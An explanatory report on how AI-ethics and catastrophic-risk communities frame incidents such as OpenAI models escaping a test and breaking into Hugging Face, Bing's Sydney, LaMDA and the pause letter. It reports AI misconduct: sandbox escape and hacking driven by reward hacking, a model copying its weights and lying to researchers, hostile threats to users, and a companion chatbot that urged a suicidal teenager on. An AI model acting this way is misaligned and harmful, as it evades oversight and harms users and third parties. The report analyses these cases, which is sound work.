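# How ethics-focused and catastrophic-risk communities interpret the same AI incidents

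## The two communities and what it means to frame an incident

Two groups of researchers and campaigners comment on nearly every serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI). The ethics-focused community studies the harm AI does to people now, such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers, and asks who holds power over the technology and who is accountable for it. The catastrophic-risk community works mainly to prevent AI from causing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Both distrust the large AI companies, but they agree less often about what an incident means.

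In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quoted Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who called the incident "a warning shot to not make them smarter". His community uses "warning shot" to mean a limited failure that people read as evidence that a much larger one is possible, and as a chance to act before it happens. Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* lists several earlier candidates, including the hostile "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and experiments in which models resorted to blackmail.

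OpenAI headed its announcement (2026) with the news that it and Hugging Face would "partner" on the incident. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called this "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* She wrote that Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security holes, and that it turned out to be OpenAI. She would have expected a person to go to prison, but the press was discussing "rogue" models instead.

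Soares and Gebru do not disagree on the facts, and both take the incident seriously. But people in their communities do not always side with them. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years, yet he sounded closer to Gebru. He told Combs that if a chemical ate through its container, nobody would marvel at it, and people would demand accountability for the spill. OpenAI soon called the incident a "warning shot" as well.

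### Four questions to ask about a frame

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, defined framing in 1993, and his definition is still the usual one. To frame an event is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the Cold War, when American officials and reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side. A text need not include all four elements, and what it omits can matter as much as what it includes.

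This report compares each incident below using these four questions. For the Hugging Face breach, the answers come from Gebru's post, Soares's comments to the Associated Press, and his interview for NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026).

| Question | Soares | Gebru |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Models capable of inventing new attacks ignored the limits of their test | OpenAI's bots broke into another company |
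| What caused it? | Developers race to make models smarter without knowing how to make them "care" | OpenAI's own conduct, which talk of rogue models hides |
| What is the moral judgement? | Carrying on like this leads to "a bad ending" | It looks like a crime, and nobody is treating it as one |
| What is the remedy? | Stop making models smarter, probably through global collaboration | Legal consequences, by implication |

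The last cell has little in it because Gebru was writing a short, informal LinkedIn post, not a policy paper. This problem will recur because people react to incidents in interviews and posts, and a remedy missing from a post may well appear in the same person's longer work.

A single word can imply what caused an incident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, Germany, argued that a company that speaks of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from its own experiment to the model. The word also encourages anthropomorphism, the description of a machine as if it had human intentions, feelings or understanding. Soares's remark that the models "didn't care" does too, although he could make most of his argument without it by saying that nobody can yet train a model to respect limits reliably.

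Evidence can settle some questions about an incident, such as what caused it, but not others, such as whether somebody belongs in prison. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' guardrails for the test, which bears directly on the cause.

The definition of an incident also matters. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that sets many common definitions, separates an AI incident, in which a system contributed to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly have led to harm. A chatbot encouraging a suicide is an incident, while a model threatening blackmail in a staged experiment is at most a hazard. Catastrophic-risk writers give hazards great weight because nobody could study the event they fear most after it happened. Ethics-focused writers tend to start from a person who has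 already been harmed.

### The ethics-focused community

This community took shape around research on algorithmic fairness in the 2010s. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Much of the community's evidence still comes from researchers who take a product already in use, measure for whom it fails, and name the company that sells it. They also use court records, leaked or published company documents, and interviews with workers.

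Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to older work in applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Critical theorists examine how institutions that look neutral keep some groups above others. Scholars of science and technology ask how laboratories, companies and states decide what gets built and what counts as knowledge about it. Someone with this training looks beyond the model when an AI system fails. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher often diagnoses a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a social and technical system that reproduces old inequalities, and asks whose interests the objective represented.

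Its best-known institutions are small. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017. Gebru started DAIR in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Academics meet at two conferences, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society.

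The remedies follow from the diagnosis. Roytburg and Miller list participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it, along with institutional governance and strong regulation. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* is blunter, calling in its subtitle to make AI a fight about power, not progress.

Two arguments against the catastrophic-risk community recur in this literature. The distraction argument is that attention to catastrophic AI risk draws money, talent and political effort away from present harms, which fall mostly on people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice": equity has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. The marketing argument is that AI companies gain from describing their products as dangerous, because danger implies power. This is easy to believe because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic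 both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, and then kept building it. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, so the marketing argument is better evidence of the companies' motives than of whether their models are dangerous.

### The catastrophic-risk community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000 and the web forum LessWrong in 2009. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the risks of advanced AI to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Roytburg and Miller summarise Bostrom as saying that work on alignment has to come before the technology because the possible outcomes are so extreme, for good or ill. They attribute a stronger claim to Yudkowsky, that any superintelligence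 built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out a version of the argument behind both positions, which runs roughly as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they also become more agentic, taking long sequences of actions towards distant goals without a human supervising each one. Their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing somewhere. Systems with very different goals also have reason to take a few of the same steps along the way, such as acquiring resources, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. His example was an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into paperclips.

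A sceptic can fairly ask why the goals should conflict at all. People who expect a conflict usually answer with small experiments. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players. Nobody had intended this behaviour, but the reward allowed it. The experiment shows that a program can earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It does not by itself show that this mismatch becomes more dangerous as systems improve, and the two communities disagree a good deal about that inference.

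*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by future Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the worry into an engineering agenda. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its camera to avoid seeing any mess (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). Nolan described the Hugging Face breach as reward hacking. The models seem to have broken in because the platform held the answers to their test.

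The catastrophic-risk community drew its money and recruits largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Many effective altruists consider preventing human extinction a moral priority. The movement's largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It also supports people who write about the field, including Justen, who discloses in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it funds the journalism centre where he works.

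The community is most concentrated in Berkeley, where MIRI and Redwood Research are neighbours. Much of its discussion happens outside journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as central platforms, and the EA Forum has a similar role. For evidence, the community relies on arguments about future systems and, increasingly, on experiments with current ones. Apollo Research, for example, gave models a goal, strongly instructed them to pursue it and watched for deception. Nolan reports that in one run, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server, then denied it to researchers posing as its developers. Nobody was harmed, and the strong instruction makes it hard to say how often this would happen unprompted. A catastrophic-risk researcher will answer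 that the experiment was meant to find out whether it could happen.

The community is split on remedies. Some members do technical work on alignment, which aims to give models the goals their developers intend; interpretability, which examines what goes on inside them; and control, a Redwood speciality, which tries to limit the damage a model can do if it is misaligned. Soares and MIRI doubt that this work will be ready in time and want governments to halt the AI race.

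### Two senses of "safety"

Both communities say they want safe AI, but they often mean different things by it. An April 2023 Washington Post guide, reprinted by ITPro Today as *Doomsday to Utopia*, noted that "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side defines for itself.

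Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, uses "safety" in the older sense. She worked on safety-critical systems before moving to AI, and she draws on system safety, an engineering discipline developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power that treats accidents as failures of a whole organisation and its controls. In a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, she objected that AI developers had confused safety with alignment. A model can do exactly what its developer wants and still be unsafe in a hospital if nobody tested it for use there. A safety engineer first asks where a system will operate and what harm it could do there, then demands evidence that the risk is tolerable in that setting.

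In the catastrophic-risk community, "safety" usually means alignment and control. Someone using the word that way would ask why training produced a model that would break into a company, Hugging Face, to pass a test, and whether a more capable model would hide its tracks. A system-safety engineer would ask who approved the test with reduced guardrails, why a path to the internet existed, and who was watching. OpenAI needed to answer both sets of questions, but a writer with only one meaning of "safety" in mind will tend to ask only one set.

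The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether it deals with biased hiring or bioterrorism. They think most safety researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice the field treats work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar view after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, not extinction. They acknowledge that their search left out the forums, where catastrophic-risk writers do much of their arguing. The review is therefore good evidence that AI safety is broader than its reputation, but weaker evidence about what the people who comment on incidents believe.

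### The objection to two camps

In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make a serious case against dividing the debate in two. They describe the two camps as stereotypes that people risk making true by repeating them. They point out that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp, and that there is only a loose correlation between views on questions such as whether AI could escape control, whether recent progress is a real step change, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. They also argue that sorting people into two groups worsens conflict by removing the members who might have explained each side to the other. Their 2024 abstract, *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, extends the warning to the dispute between cautious and accelerationist views of AI.

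They also dislike the usual labels. Calling one group "near term" and the other "long term" makes the first sound short-sighted and flatters the second. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side when several of the leading moral philosophers working on AI are on the other. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination doesn't endanger the people who suffer it. "Ethics-focused" and "catastrophic-risk" avoid some of these problems.

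Still, Bristow and colleagues suggest that the groups differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. The catastrophic-risk community expects it eventually if development continues, while the ethics community considers the risk negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. That was a fair description in 2023. The Hugging Face breach makes "negligible" harder to defend, though it fell short of the permanent loss of control that Soares fears, because OpenAI could still identify the models and cut off their access. The groups also differ in manners. Bristow and colleagues had heard of alignment researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI, which is an ordinary question on LessWrong but felt like an interrogation at the conferences.

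The objection seems right about individuals but less damaging to a comparison of groups. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers on each side write papers mostly with others on the same side, so the division is more than a stereotype. But there are probably more than two groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three, and pointed to business revenue and national security as motives in the debate. Campaigners have also begun to combine the concerns. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI described a single movement with "two big buckets", one for acute harms such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises and one for existential threats.

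Several people who matter to the incidents belong to neither community. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan became known for exposing AI products that do not work, which resembles the work of the ethics-focused community, but their argument that AI is a "normal technology" is mainly about how slowly institutions absorb inventions. Scholars of military law, who had much to say about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, ask whether a use of AI is lawful and who has the authority to forbid it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins is not a member of Gebru's community, but he made a comment about the Hugging Face breach that she could have made. He said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not the marketing team.

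This report sorts writers by institutional home and self-description, and flags the doubtful cases. A writer's opinion of an incident is a poor guide to membership, and using it would make the comparison circular, because groups sorted by how they read events will read events differently. Soares and Gebru are easy to place. Khlaaf calls herself a safety engineer, but she works at AI Now and shares its concern with corporate power, so she counts as ethics-focused, with a flag. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who co-founded the AI safety non-profit LawZero, counts as catastrophic-risk, although he came to the subject late, from mainstream machine learning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is harder to place. He used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and now works at its Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where researchers study both present and future harms. His past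 puts him on the catastrophic-risk side, but he told Nolan that the models in the July breach had never departed from the goal OpenAI set them.

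## Chatbots that seemed alive and the call for a pause, 2022 to 2023

The earliest incident was almost entirely an argument about what a chatbot was, rather than what it had done. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, had spent months testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased conversational language model, and had become convinced that it was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku (2022), whose article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* appeared in the Washington Post on 11 June.

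Lemoine had transcribed nine conversations with LaMDA. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one in which the chatbot claimed to be a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. Lemoine hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and took his complaints to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July. A company spokesperson said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it".

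The transcript does little to settle whether LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine (2022) disclosed in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a colleague had joined several sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, though never LaMDA's replies. In one edited prompt, he told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Google had trained LaMDA to continue conversations plausibly, so it could have agreed whether or not it was sentient.

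Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team until the company pushed them out. Six days after the story broke, they wrote in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (Gebru and Mitchell, 2022) that they were not surprised. They had given the warning in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google, written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that stitches together language from patterns in its training data without any connection to meaning. In a passage that Hot Air reprinted (*We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, 2022), Gebru and Mitchell explained that fluent text can lead people to perceive a "mind" where there is only pattern matching. They also worried that excitement about conscious machines would draw attention away from the real problems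 with AI, an early version of the distraction argument.

This argument contains two claims. The first, that people will see minds in chatbots whether or not there are any, has held up. Mitchell expected more people to follow Lemoine, according to Vice's *Google's AI isn't sentient but it is biased and terrible*, and they did. Prater (2022), *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'*, now has a caption saying that many others have become convinced that chatbots are conscious. The second claim, that a language model only recombines what it has read, is a poor guide to what later models could do. Some of them invented new attacks to get into Hugging Face.

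The LaMDA incident was less relevant to the catastrophic-risk community, whose central argument is about what a capable system might do. A system doesn't have to be conscious to do harm. The closest the two camps came to an exchange was on Twitter, where Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, denied that his company's talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) had fed Lemoine's belief. Bender replied sarcastically that a company claiming to make progress towards AGI apparently had no influence on what people thought of chatbots, according to Fortune's *Google AI researchers sentient chatbot claims ridiculed by experts* (2022). Brundage was defending his employer, which makes him a poor representative of any community here.

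### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a test version of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. It sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and it could turn hostile. It told one user, who had published the confidential rules Microsoft gave it, "My rules are more important than not harming you". When another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user".

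Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, collected these exchanges on LessWrong under the title *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. But he also raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing might be running on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures like these might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, more failures like Sydney's were likely as models grew.

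A commenter under Hubinger's post proposed a more mundane explanation. Microsoft might have taken an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, trained it on sample dialogues and rushed it out without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the technology out without more training.

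This explanation has held up better. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, and OpenAI's own version of the model did not behave like Sydney. That counts against the idea that size had made the problem unmanageable. Another commenter took it as good news but was appalled by Microsoft's "arrogant, dangerous incompetence", a judgement that would fit easily into an ethics-focused critique.

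Others in the catastrophic-risk community disagreed about how much to make of it. In a post called *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong user volunteered to panic while everyone else was calm, but labelled the reasoning "mostly speculative". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving who had written at length about AI takeover, was less alarmed. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the chatbot's behaviour was the first sign of such a takeover. His best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and he doubted that its training could easily produce the problems he feared most.

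That is close to what Bender would say. Weil's profile of her in New York magazine that winter began with a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller had published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks for help, the octopus does not know what a bear is. On this view, Sydney's threats expressed no intention, and the person who felt threatened had read one into them.

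The Stochastic Parrots paper had also called work on imitating human behaviour a "bright line" in ethical AI development, a passage that Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, quoted a month after the Bing launch. By that standard, Microsoft was to blame for releasing Sydney, a chatbot that talked about its feelings, before the company understood how people would use it. Lemoine instead told readers that Bing felt like "watching the train wreck happen in real time", according to Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient says*.

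So the two communities could have agreed that most of the cause was a rushed product built on a model that reproduces human drama. They disagreed about whether the incident mattered beyond Bing. Pointing out that Sydney didn't mean its threats is a good answer to someone who thinks it was alive, but a weaker one to Hubinger, who was concerned that its developers had neither intended nor prevented the behaviour. Still, Sydney could do little except write and search the web. As another commenter noted, a dangerous system needs both bad aims and the ability to act on them, and Sydney was evidence only about the aims.

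### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

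The signatories called for a pause because, they argued, labs were in "an out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first paper they cited as evidence was "Stochastic Parrots".

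Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, whose paper the letter had cited, criticized the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They replied that the harms of "so-called AI" are already present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their main objection, in an extract that Axbom (2023) posted, was that language that makes machines sound like minds leads people to trust the output too much and gives the machine a responsibility that belongs to its builders.

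Both documents proposed policy, so Entman's four questions have fuller answers here than for a social media post.

| Question | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Labs are building systems that nobody can reliably control | Companies exploit workers, take data and concentrate power |
| What caused it? | A race that has outrun planning | Corporate decisions driven by profit |
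| What is the moral judgement? | Unelected tech leaders should not decide this for everyone | Builders are responsible for what their products do |
| What is the remedy? | A pause, then audits, oversight, watermarking and liability | Enforced transparency, disclosure of training data, accountability for outputs and protection for workers |

The remedies overlap a good deal. The reply even endorsed the line about unelected tech leaders, but added that academics enjoying an AI boom shouldn't decide either, and that people affected by these systems should have a say. Apart from the pause itself, the two sides disagreed mostly about the top two rows.

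Some of the criticism was unfair. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", but the letter's first two questions were about propaganda and jobs, and it called for liability for harm caused by AI. Her objection that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" was stronger, since a verifiable pause would need a definition. The phrase "digital minds" also invited objections from people worried about anthropomorphism, though the argument for a pause did not depend on the systems having minds.

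Bender also argued in a thread that talk of doom works as marketing, because it makes AI companies look more powerful than they are. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* cited the thread among the worthwhile critiques. This is an odd charge against a letter asking those companies to stop work, though companies can profit from a campaign they ignore. The companies did ignore the letter, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that it had no effect on the industry's pace.

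### The extinction statement and the "schism"

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat preventing human extinction by AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning. Because the statement was so short, people who would never have agreed on a policy could sign it. It also omitted all the present harms that the pause letter had at least mentioned.

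Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and Bender responded in Scientific American by listing harms from products already on sale: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. In *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future*, Burrell compared the executives who signed to the Wizard of Oz telling Dorothy to pay no attention to the man behind the curtain. She thought that by declaring that the power was in the machine, they hid how much wealth and power they stood to gain.

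Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to collect the signatures, pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. Some people also tried to address both concerns. Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, signed a statement on AI harms from scholars at the FAccT conference. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI harms*, Nelson shared it along with her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

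By summer journalists were describing a schism between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender argued in a July 2023 blog post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", that the two groups could not have split because they had never been united. Research on the harms of automated systems had its own history, and the people warning of rogue AI had mostly not built on it. She also objected that the word suggested a debate between comparable positions, when in her view one side was documenting real harm and the other feared a fantasy.

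Her history is largely right. Bristow and colleagues also trace the groups to different disciplines, with alignment coming partly out of control theory. But separate origins don't show that one of the groups has nothing useful to contribute. Bristow and colleagues record the other side's complaint that ethics researchers answered arguments with insults such as "spicy autocorrect".

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

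Hardly anyone making the distraction argument in 2023 set it out step by step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did it for them, using articles by critics including Gebru and the editors of *Nature*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this is a reconstruction partly by an opponent. It runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
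2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.

The argument is valid, so it succeeds if its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, almost eight times its 2022 level. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, and that a better-funded field could also spend more on present harms. They also note that many academics and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives.

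These are fair points against that version of the argument, but a critic can use a simpler one. Sridhar and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema that people and institutions have limited attention, and that worry about a rogue superintelligence could use up the attention of regulators, the public and researchers. This leads to three predictions, some of which could be right and others wrong.

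The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

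Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the adjusted p-value, which researchers usually consider statistically significant below 0.05.

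| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts, though only one is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would have been real evidence for the argument if the larger third study had found it again, but that study didn't. People in every group of the third study also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than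 existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Daniel Friedrich got a similar result from a much smaller survey, a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Among the 82 students surveyed, concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias had a correlation of 0.28. Students who had to think about safety first were somewhat more supportive of policy against bias. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, and students may not be representative of other groups. The survey adds a little support to Hoes and Gilardi's finding but is too weak to rely on alone.

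Some readers took these findings too far. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, declared that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". She and Gilardi tested whether reading a few headlines changes what people tell a survey straight afterwards. People can rate every risk as very worrying in a survey, but parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose which risks to address. Months of coverage might also affect people differently from five headlines.

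The evidence on money and lawmakers' time is patchier and points both ways. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Technology companies were cutting staff of many kinds at the time, so this doesn't show that the cuts funded the research. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and three of the four discussions of risk at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were mainly about catastrophic dangers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, recount that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament.

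But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Joy Buolamwini, a critic of extinction talk, welcomed its breadth. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR another $1.1 million that August, and ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work that was largely about present harms. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it makes a large diversion of money or political effort from present harms in 2023 look unlikely. Smaller diversions, such as in the summit's agenda, remain possible.

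The two communities also disagree about how large the risk of extinction is, which no count of money or headlines can settle. If the risk is negligible, any attention it gets is wasted, even if present harms lose no money or attention as a result, but if it is substantial, attending to it is no more a distraction than attending to pandemics. Calling it a distraction therefore assumes an answer to the question on which the communities disagree.

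### Habits that outlasted the arguments

The ethics-focused community remained suspicious of anthropomorphism. In January 2026, Bender (2026) was still arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" refers to no coherent set of technologies. Her keywords included the Eliza effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's output, named after a 1960s chatbot. This suspicion prepared the community well for cases in which people came to harm after growing attached to chatbots. It helps less in judging what a system can do, because a model can be dangerous without understanding anything in Bender's sense. Critics also revived the marketing argument when Anthropic withheld a model in April 2026.

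Catastrophic-risk writers continued to treat small failures as previews of large ones, and in 2025 the institute behind the pause letter demanded a prohibition on superintelligence. Some of them saw a problem with this approach. Long after Sydney was gone, a commenter under Hubinger's post argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wasn't already worried can dismiss it as a minor bug that has been fixed. In Sydney's case, Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations within days, and most of the threats stopped.

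## Companion chatbots and the deaths of users, 2024 to 2026

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, the chatbot that Lemoine took for a person, and wanted to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers left and founded Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or personalities users have invented. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024.

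His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Most of what the public knows about Sewell's use of the app comes from her allegations. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) includes these allegations, which the judge had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead.

According to Garcia, Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He quit his school basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. In their last exchange, he told that character he could come home to it right then, and it urged him to. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing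 the family, adds in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that the app's safeguards failed when he mentioned suicide.

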